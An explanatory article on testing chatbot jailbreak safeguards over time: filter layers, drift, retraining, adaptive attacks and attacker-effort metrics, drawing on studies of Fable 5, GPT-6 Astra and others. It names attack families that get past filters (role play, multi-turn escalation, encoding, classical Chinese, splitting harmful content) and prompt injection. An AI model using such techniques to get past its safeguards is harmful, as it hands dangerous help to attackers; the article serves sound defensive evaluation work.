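# Re-testing chatbot safety filters as new jailbreaks appear

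## What a safety test result says, and for how long

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude try to stop them from helping with tasks such as making weapons and breaking into other people's computers. Users who want that help keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce what its protections should have blocked. Providers, government institutes and academics test the protections against jailbreaks and publish the results, usually as a percentage. The tests use only attacks already known on the day of the test, so it is uncertain how long the percentage will remain accurate.

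In early 2023 ChatGPT users traded jailbreaks openly on Reddit and on sites that collected them. Many of these jailbreaks had the model play a character with no rules. When OpenAI adjusted the model and a popular version stopped working, somebody would post a new one. Researchers began studying jailbreaks the same year. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) credits two papers from 2023 with finding that jailbreaks carry over from one model to another, so a patch by one company does little about the technique. By 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute listed the discovery of new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that affect its testing.

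### The layers of protection

The innermost protection is refusal training. After a model has learned language from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples, some of which teach it to decline harmful requests. The provider then puts safety filters, or guardrails, around the model. These are separate and usually much smaller classifiers that check the user's request, the chatbot's answer, or both. Later, staff and automated systems search stored conversations for misuse that the filters missed. Account controls determine who may use the system and how strictly it treats them.

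Anthropic lists all four for its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it defended in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives much the same list of safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Academic taxonomies are more detailed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) has six stages, some of which fall between the two filters, such as rewriting the user's prompt to neutralise it or steering the model while it generates.

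A filter can have several parts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the company's testing of the model, describes a two-step cybersecurity filter. A probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and uses very little compute, screens all traffic. A larger classifier then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block. After a block, users on most interfaces get an answer from a less capable model.

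The case for stacking layers is that an attack which slips past one will run into the next. How much a second layer adds depends on whether the two fail on the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the relation out. If two filters let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their failures were unrelated (ρ = 0), but 5.5% at ρ = 0.5. In tests of seven safeguards around two small open models, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the safeguards did not fail independently, although much of the overlap came from some harmful requests being easier to extract than others, whatever the defence. Scores taken one safeguard at a time also gave a poor forecast of the whole. Composed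 from the parts, the share of harmless requests wrongly refused should have been 60%, and it was 83%. Nobody would ship such a stack, and the models date from 2023, so the exact figures may not carry over to current products. The warning about adding up separate scores probably does.

The filter is the layer a provider can change fastest, because it is a separate program that can be retrained and replaced without changing the chatbot. In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers of a way past Fable 5's safeguards reached the US government. Anthropic had an improved classifier ready less than three weeks later, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). New refusal training, by contrast, alters the same weights that produce every other answer, so the developer has to check the whole model again. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour.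 OpenAI's big gain in refusals came with a new model. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the tests count

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't have to start again for every question. The line between the two is blurry. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic uses "universal" only for techniques that unblock most or all cybersecurity tasks, but in its redeployment announcement it refers to an entire class of harmful behaviours. People also disagree about whether a given trick is a jailbreak at all. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and that Anthropic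 replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work on the same principle. Examples include role play and gradual escalation over many turns, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list attacks that switch languages or encode the text. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of attack prompts and harmless prompts that testers use to score a system, together with the rule for judging its answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed built theirs from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests and matching harmless ones, plus 400 more harmless prompts from a second collection.

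The rule for judging whether an attack succeeded deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a model may comply and still give a useless answer. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a hard science exam from 74% to as low as 32%. Whoever writes the rule decides whether a confident wrong answer counts as a successful attack. In its cybersecurity tests of Fable 5, Anthropic used tasks that somewhat older models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would suggest that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked skill.

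Such a suite produces three rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer, normally measured for the whole system. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that a filter lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Readers easily confuse the attack success rate with the false negative rate, but they differ because the model may still refuse an attack that the filter lets through.

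Many filters score each request and block any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The invented counts below show one filter's results at three thresholds on 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests.

| Threshold | Attacks let through | False negative rate | Harmless requests blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
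| 0.9 | 120 | 12% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 5% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2% | 300 | 3% |

A seller could truthfully advertise this filter as blocking 88% of attacks or 98%, depending on its threshold. The tradeoff for the higher figure is worse in real traffic, where attacks are rare. If a million requests included 100 attacks of the same kind, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would stop 10 more attacks and block about 29,000 more harmless requests.

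Whether blocking innocent requests is worth it depends on what one successful attack could do. For Fable 5, Anthropic decided it was and deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably innocent. It calls this range of requests the safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. Moving a threshold only trades wrongly blocked requests against missed attacks, but a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company improved its classifier by rewriting its rules and retraining it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The announcement is less exact about harmful requests, on which Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger."

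### Four conditions on every result

A safety test result applies to one version of a system, one set of attacks, one level of attacker effort and one date. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold.

The version tested includes everything between the user and the answer, including thresholds. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. After a suspension, it returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, and a new biology classifier followed on 7 August. A test from early June therefore covers only the launch version. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, and its *System Card* (2026) makes a new claim for that model, that there is no evidence so far of a jailbreak of critical severity. Sometimes the system tested is not the one on sale. In a public competition to break Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, participants attacked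 an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with the same classifier and a similar probe. This was a reasonable stand-in for Fable 5, but the result applies to Opus 4.8 with those safeguards.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give an unusually clear example of how a result depends on the attack set. One guard classifier held attack success to 3% against an automated search for working prompts, but to only 19% against an attack in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, even though this second attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget. One of their probes did worse. Given pairs of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, it ranked the harmful one higher 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts that the attack had optimised.

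The amount of effort testers put in matters because a safeguard that holds for an afternoon may fail after a weekend of attempts. Testers from the AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards on single questions, and about two more days to make partial progress on longer automated tasks.

A safety test can only include attacks that people know how to try when it is run. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a set of filters that, by its own account, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Further testing then showed that the filters remained vulnerable to two broad families of attack, those that break harmful content into innocent-looking pieces and those that have the model disguise its answer. The 4.4% figure still holds for the attacks in the original test, but it was not a forecast for later ones.

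### "This filter blocks 98% of jailbreaks"

This sentence commits its author to little. It doesn't specify the version, threshold, attack set or date, or whether the attackers had one try or a thousand. It also gives no false positive rate, so a filter that blocks everything would appear to do better.

Even the 98% is ambiguous. Suppose the chatbot alone refuses 90% of the attacks, and adding the filter cuts the success rate to 2%. Then 98% of attacks fail, but the filter has stopped only 80% of those the chatbot would have answered. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting the success rate both without the filters (86%) and with them (4.4%), so a reader can calculate that the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

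An average can also hide which attacks work best. If a suite has ten attack families of 100 prompts each, a filter that stops every prompt in nine families and 80 in the tenth will score 98%. An attacker will use the tenth family, where 20% of the prompts get through. Retries also help the attacker. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and attempts were independent, 50 attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one success.

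The precision of a 98% result also depends on sample size. If the filter blocked 980 of 1,000 attacks, sampling error puts the true rate between about 97% and 99%. If it blocked 49 of 50, the range is about 89% to nearly 100%. Both ranges assume that future attacks resemble those in the suite, so they don't account for families of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A usable version of the claim would need more detail. For example, on 1 September, version 3 of the filter, set to a threshold of 0.5 and placed in front of a named model, blocked 980 of 1,000 attacks from ten listed families. Each prompt was tried once, and none was adapted to this filter. The filter also blocked 300 of 10,000 harmless requests.

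### Testing again, as distinct from monitoring and retraining

Re-evaluation means testing a system already in use to find out whether an earlier result still holds. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats it as a separate duty from testing before release. A developer first gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough to deploy, and then needs a plan for regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can invalidate that finding. Both kinds of testing use fixed test suites and red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports new rounds of automated red-teaming alongside regression tests, which re-run the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and so can show only whether those jailbreaks are still blocked.

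Unlike a test suite, live monitoring covers real users, and it is good for counting false alarms. Anthropic found that its second-generation filters refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month of traffic to an earlier Claude model. Monitoring is much worse for counting missed attacks, because an attack that nobody noticed looks like an ordinary conversation in the logs.

Retraining a filter produces a new version with no test results, so Anthropic had to measure its June classifier from scratch. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Tests run before the launch could not have shown either result.

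## How filters lose effectiveness without being changed

A filter that reads only text gives the same prompt the same score until the filter is updated. Its error rates can still rise, because they are averages over the prompts people send, and those prompts change. A probe, such as the one that screens traffic to Fable 5, reads the chatbot's internal activations, so its score for the same prompt can also change when the chatbot is updated.

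### Four causes of decline

Drift is a change over time in the mix of attacks or harmless requests that a filter receives. In 2023, users of the website JailbreakChat posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and the favourites changed over the year. A filter trained on the spring's favourites would have received more and more prompts unlike its training examples.

A filter can also become less effective when harmless requests change, because providers use such requests to set its threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a filter called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless examples. They set its threshold to block 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, it blocked between 12% and 27%, depending on the underlying chatbot. The experiment compared prompts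 from two sources, not two dates, but it gives an idea of how many more harmless prompts a filter might block once users start asking for different things.

New attack families can appear suddenly. The Chinese security company Sangfor put a filter into production on 30 March 2026 and over the next two months found 15 new kinds of threat that it had to add to the filter's coverage. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six of them, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese and requests disguised in mathematical notation. A filter may also catch attacks in an unfamiliar form but fail to distinguish them from harmless prompts. On a new style of role play, the March filter caught 97% of the attacks but also blocked 67% of the harmless role-play prompts in the test.

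A filter can also lose effectiveness when the list of things it is supposed to stop changes. Sangfor's customers include banks, which may want to block requests for help with gambling. Nobody had trained the March filter on that subject, and it caught only 43% of such requests. The rest got through in ordinary wording, without a jailbreak.

The remaining cause is an update to the chatbot, its instructions or its tools. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how model updates affect probes. They used 16 pairs of older and newer versions of publicly available models. They trained probes on the older version and set each threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to the newer version without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case,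 detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

In both cases the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. The scores had shifted, but the threshold had not. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the prompts' ranking stays the same, but about 9% of the harmless prompts now score above the threshold.

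Not every update changes the scores that much. Most updates in Shire and Kim's first group turned a raw language model into a chat model, a step providers normally take before launch, and false positives at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. Their second group includes four updates from one released chat model to its successor, which is much closer to how a product changes after launch. One of the four halved detection, one more than doubled false positives, and two had little effect. The two groups also differ in the prompts used and in how the models processed them, so the results don't show whether the kind of update explains the difference.

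Simulations have produced worse results. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that safety classifiers collapsed when noise shifted their numerical inputs by only 1% to 2%, yet remained confident in their wrong answers. Real updates would probably do more damage than this noise, according to the paper. Shire and Kim's results suggest otherwise, at least for probes, since real updates moved the scores without scrambling their order. That kind of failure is easier to fix, but only if the provider notices it.

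Smaller changes may have no effect. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) re-tested probes after changing only the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives its chatbot. Across 25 other dates, probes in the model's deeper layers never missed more than 0.3% of jailbreaks. A change of persona seems to matter more. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that giving a model a different personality in its system prompt changes how well it resists jailbreaks. This finding concerns the model's own refusals, but if those weaken, a provider that relies on both refusals and a filter has less protection even if the filter works as before.

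New features also change what reaches a filter. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that existing kinds of probe performed poorly when inputs went from short to long. A probe that worked well on short questions could therefore become less effective when a provider starts accepting whole books. If a chatbot can browse the web, attackers can plant instructions in the pages it reads. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 30,552 distinct planted instructions from production traffic, none of which would reach a filter that checks only the user's message.

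### The JailbreaksOverTime study

To measure drift on its own, researchers need dated attacks and a chatbot that doesn't change. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real ones from WildChat, a set of logs from a publicly available chatbot. The team searched the logs by hand for hidden jailbreaks.

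About 900 of the jailbreaks are real posts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Collecting them took a lot of work. After the team removed duplicates, an existing dataset had 2,674 candidates, but most were explicit role-play stories, single-purpose tricks or other unsuitable material.

The other 3,000 are simulated. The team retrieved 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, which gave them 76 distinct universal jailbreaks and a record of the votes for each. They had no record of how often anyone used these jailbreaks, so they estimated it from the votes. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks, and each draw had an equal chance of representing one of two imaginary users. A novice picks whatever is popular. If jailbreak *i* has vᵢ more upvotes than downvotes, the novice chooses it with probability

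vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ),

where m is the number of jailbreaks on the site and negative totals count as zero. An experienced user follows trends, so the formula is the same except that the speed at which votes are rising replaces the total. Each jailbreak entered the pool on the day when its votes peaked. Because a universal jailbreak is only a wrapper, the team then attached a different harmful request to each one.

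In one study, researchers trained a filter on the first month of data, using a small Llama model with three billion parameters, and left it unchanged for the following nine months. Its false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

This decline is steep in relative terms, but the filter was very good to begin with. PromptGuard, a ready-made general filter from Meta, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks over the whole period, even with its threshold set to allow 1% false positives. At that setting, the unchanged filter, which had been trained on the right kind of attack, missed only 2.5% in its last month, when it was nine months old.

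### Retraining a filter on its own labels

The obvious remedy is to have people label each week's prompts and to retrain the filter on them. That is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried letting the filter supply the labels:

1. People label all the prompts from the first month, and the team trains the filter on them.
2. The filter scores every prompt that arrives in the following week.
3. Its verdicts, right or wrong, become the labels for those prompts, which join the training set.
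4. The team retrains the filter on everything collected so far and uses the new version for the next week.

The team then repeats the process from the second step, with no further human labels. Training the filter on its own answers works when new jailbreaks differ only a little from old ones. The filter recognises a slightly altered version, and training on that version helps it recognise the next alteration.

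With false positives held at 0.1%, the retrained filter detected 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the filter that the team never retrained. Having people label every prompt each week also gave 99.7%, so the free labels worked as well as human labels. The team repeated this comparison ten times with different random seeds. The unchanged filter's result has a margin of plus or minus two percentage points, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

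The team also varied how often they retrained the filter. For this experiment, it started with one week of human labels instead of a month. The table shows the share of jailbreaks detected, with false positives held at 0.3%.

| Training after the first week | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Retrained on its own labels | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
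| Never retrained | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

A filter that started with a full month of human labels did equally well whether the team retrained it weekly or monthly, so the middle row does not show that filters always need weekly retraining. In the last month of data, this filter detected 99.7% of jailbreaks on either schedule, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. In the top row, where the labels were correct, even retraining every two months barely reduced performance.

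The retraining interval matters mainly when the labels are poor. A filter that has learned from only a week of examples mislabels more of what follows, and retraining builds those mistakes into the next version. With one week of labels and a looser limit of 1% false positives, detection was 97.5% with weekly retraining, 96.3% with retraining every two months, and 98.0% with no retraining. Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, so the half-point gap between weekly retraining and none could be noise, but there is no sign that retraining helped.

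Attempts to save computing power had similar problems. When the team retrained the filter only on the half of the prompts it was least certain about, detection at 1% false positives was 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a filter that was not retrained. Those prompts are the most likely to have wrong labels. A design that used less computing power by training only the model's last layer fell from 96.4% to 95.6% when trained on its own labels, but reached 99.9% with human labels.

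### Recognising jailbreaks by their effect

Self-labelling can't be expected to work on an attack that looks nothing like earlier ones, so Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does, regardless of its wording. A universal jailbreak by definition also works for other harmful requests, and the monitor relies on this.

The monitor starts with conversations in which the chatbot has given an answer that a moderation tool rates as harmful. A language model separates the user's prompt into the harmful request and the wrapper around it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests, each asking for a different type of harm, into the same wrapper and sends the resulting prompts to a small test model. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

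Counting types of harm rather than harmful answers avoids a common mistake. A long prompt written for one purpose may cause the test model to ignore the substituted request and answer the original one ten times, producing ten harmful answers of the same type.

The monitor did worse than the retrained filter on the 2023 data. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. The monitor did better than the retrained filter on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that search for text that makes a model comply. Neither attack appears in the training data. Among the prompts that produced a harmful answer, the monitor caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks, while the retrained filter caught 14% and 10%.

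The filter had learned the style of human-written jailbreaks from 2023, and text found by a search program reads differently. This makes little difference to the monitor, because the wrapper still unlocks other requests. It does matter when the language model has to separate the request from the wrapper. Most of the monitor's misses occurred because the model failed to do this when the wrapper was partly gibberish.

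The monitor can't replace a filter because it acts only after the chatbot has given a harmful answer, and by design it misses jailbreaks that work for a single request. It would presumably also miss one that works on the provider's chatbot but not on the test model. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the filter's training data. The two methods fail on different prompts. In the 2023 data, the monitor caught 75% of the harmful exchanges that the filter missed.

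### Is drift slow enough for routine retraining?

Piet and colleagues attribute the success of self-labelling to slow drift. But routine retraining is enough only if attacks change slowly, the filter labels new attacks correctly, the definition of harm and the chatbot stay the same, and attackers don't respond to the filter.

There is evidence that attacks change slowly, but it covers only ten months of 2023 and only single-turn, human-written, universal jailbreaks. More than three quarters of the attacks come from the simulation, in which about half of the draws favour the jailbreaks with the most votes. This keeps old jailbreaks in circulation, so some of the slowness may result from how the simulation models user behaviour. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) offers some support from real conversations, in which the toxicity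 and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly stable over time. But a completely new trick can be as simple and polite as an old one, so this stability is little help in predicting whether a filter would catch it.

Sangfor's experience in 2026 is the best evidence that new threats appear quickly, because it comes from live traffic. Sangfor counted fifteen new threats in two months, or about one every four days. The count is biased because the company was describing the success of its own product and included new categories of harm as well as new attacks. Ming and colleagues tested the filter on threats it had already let through, so the low scores show how badly a filter can do on a new threat, rather than the share of all attacks that got past it.

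Malware detection has better-dated records than jailbreak detection, and they show slow change within families along with occasional jumps when a new family arrives. In an experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), researchers trained a detector on three months of files and tested it on each later month. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total. The unchanged detector caught 97% to 99% of malware from known families, but between 70% and 96% of malware from new ones. Monthly retraining raised detection in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5%. Jailbreaks may well follow the same pattern of change.

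Self-labelling works worst during such a jump. A filter that catches 14% of successful GCG attacks would label the other 86% as harmless and then train on those labels. Sangfor's March filter would have done the same with 57% of the gambling requests. These are calculations, not experimental results, but retraining on mostly wrong labels seems unlikely to help, however often a provider does it.

Detecting unusual prompts automatically doesn't fully solve the problem. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, a filter that updates itself when incoming prompts look abnormal. Two of the new categories were misinformation, one about territorial sovereignty and the other about physical safety, and prompts in both read like ordinary text. The filter's detector never flagged them, so the filter never adapted.

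New categories of harm also break Piet and colleagues' explicit assumption that the correct label for a prompt never changes. The assumption is reasonable for a request to build a weapon, but it fails when a customer or a regulator adds gambling to the list of harms. Prompts that were correctly labelled harmless last month, including those in the training set, are now mislabelled. Retraining on the old labels would reinforce the errors, so somebody has to notice the change in policy and provide new examples.

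Piet and colleagues also treat the chatbot as fixed, but providers replace their models, and the failures that Shire and Kim measured occur as soon as the new version goes live. A weekly schedule could leave a probe with a useless threshold for up to a week. Providers therefore have to retrain or recalibrate the probe whenever they update the model, regardless of the schedule.

The attackers in the 2023 study don't know that the filter exists, or at least don't adjust their prompts to get around it. Real attackers can, and the AI Security Institute's testers got past Fable 5's safeguards on single questions in far less time than any retraining interval in the study. Attackers can also spread a request over many turns. Sangfor's system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so neither study shows how quickly multi-turn attacks change.

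The argument therefore holds only when ordinary users share variations on known jailbreaks, the filter starts with plenty of good labels, and the chatbot stays the same. Much of a provider's everyday traffic may fit that description, so routine retraining is worth doing. But providers need to respond to the other three causes of decline when they occur, and they can't learn when that is from a schedule.

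### Noticing the decline

A failing filter doesn't produce error messages. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% looks normal until somebody labels a sample of its decisions, which may take days or weeks. Leong instead tried monitoring the distribution of the filter's scores, with an alarm that goes off if the latest 100 or 200 scores no longer resemble those from a quiet reference period.

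In 800 simulated runs, the monitor correctly detected 87% of the changes, after about 40 prompts on average with the shorter window. These were large, artificial changes, in which a stream of harmless prompts turned into one consisting mostly of harmful prompts. In real traffic, a new attack family would make up only a small share of prompts. False alarms became about five times as common on varied, production-like traffic until Leong recalibrated the monitor. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, and the filter may still be working well.

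*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of telling a new kind of attack from a switch between known ones. Its method compares the activations produced by recent attack prompts with those of each known attack method. It raises an alarm only if, three times in a row, no known method explains the last ten prompts. In the paper's tests, it detected 46% of the unseen methods, and a version that uses the whole history detected 65%. Both versions need a stream of attack prompts to begin with, so they can't help with attacks that nobody has separated from other traffic.

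Updates to the chatbot are easier to check, since the provider knows when they happen. Shire and Kim propose keeping the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold and scoring them again with the new model. The provider can then estimate the new false positive rate from the average and spread of the new scores. In the first group of updates, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. Papers most often report how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but a check based on that kind of score flagged 2% of the cases in which the rate had changed that much. To find out how many attacks now get through, the provider has to run labelled attacks against the updated system, because the stored harmless prompts can't show this.

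## Attackers who adapt, and measuring the effort they need

Drift would happen even if no attacker knew that a filter existed, but some attackers know about the filter and study it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the particular defence under test, learning from every prompt that the filter blocks or lets through.

A suite of fixed prompts can't detect when an attacker finds a new way past a filter. Suppose a text filter blocks 980 of 1,000 stored attacks in January. If nobody changes the filter, it will block the same 980 in June, even if somebody found a way past it in March that works every time. The score monitoring that Leong tried would probably miss the new attack too, because the attacker looked for prompts that the filter scores as harmless.

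### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks got past all 12 defences, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Only two of the re-tests concerned jailbreaks. They covered RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. The best adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten defences against prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material the chatbot reads, such as an email. One of these defences, a training method called MetaSecAlign, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but let through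 96% of the adaptive ones.

Four of the ten are filters. The table shows how they performed when placed in front of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of queries is the median needed for a first success, excluding cases where the attack had not succeeded after 800 queries.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
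| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard scored perfectly against the fixed attack and made the adaptive attack take more effort, but the assistant it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The fixed attack also never succeeded against a different model, GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence. That model would have scored perfectly on a test suite built from the fixed attack, yet the adaptive attack succeeded against it 75% of the time.

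The attacking program's access to each filter's confidence score, which a chatbot user would not normally see, doesn't explain why the attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with over 500 participants, who had much less information. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. However, the results are only indirect evidence about the larger jailbreak filters around a model such as Fable 5, because the filters tested are mostly small classifiers built to catch prompt injection.

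### Hours, queries and dollars

Nasr and colleagues asked whether an attacker with ample resources could break each defence, and deliberately did not study how hard it was. If every defence can be broken, knowing that doesn't help anyone choose between two defences or notice that one is getting weaker. Effort can help with both, and testers measure it as the expert hours, queries or money needed to find a universal jailbreak.

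Measuring effort also avoids a problem with success rates when the attackers are people. In the competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an unfiltered Gemini model, and 23.8% succeeded against the same model when PromptGuard protected it. The difference more likely comes from who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted a prompt that worked than from PromptGuard helping the attackers.

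The AI Security Institute (AISI) usually reports the effort needed for a jailbreak in hours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. The second took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new jailbreak. Both jailbreaks were universal, and AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

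The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, a generous reading of a comparison between two systems. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave less flattering comparisons in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He said that a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests took about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and that the newest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to jailbreak. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. He also calls hours a "pretty rough metric."

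AISI's results from 2026 are similar. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This was probably the test described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, in which AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. AISI took a similar amount of time, a few hours, to get past Fable 5's safeguards on single questions. In February 2026 it also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

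Providers often report a different kind of figure. OpenAI reports a 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, but readers can't tell from that how long a determined attacker would need to jailbreak it.

The research organisation FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques against several companies' flagship models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For these two models, they report a lower bound on the cost instead of calling them secure.

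These prices depend heavily on the attacker's skill. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% for random search. The prices cover only static attacks, since Timm and colleagues excluded all methods that adapt to the target's responses. They note that such methods cost more but can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

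Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts had found one some weeks earlier. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Still, a test in which static attacks fail doesn't measure how much effort an adaptive attacker would need.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published figures on attackers' effort against several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters behind the company's 4.4% jailbreak success rate. The constitution is a list of plain-language rules about what content is and isn't allowed. Anthropic trains the filters on examples that a language model writes from these rules. In the first generation, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer while the chatbot was still writing it.

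*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test. Over two months, 183 active participants tried to get a protected Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent about 4,700 hours by the best estimate, and more than 3,000 by a cautious one. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

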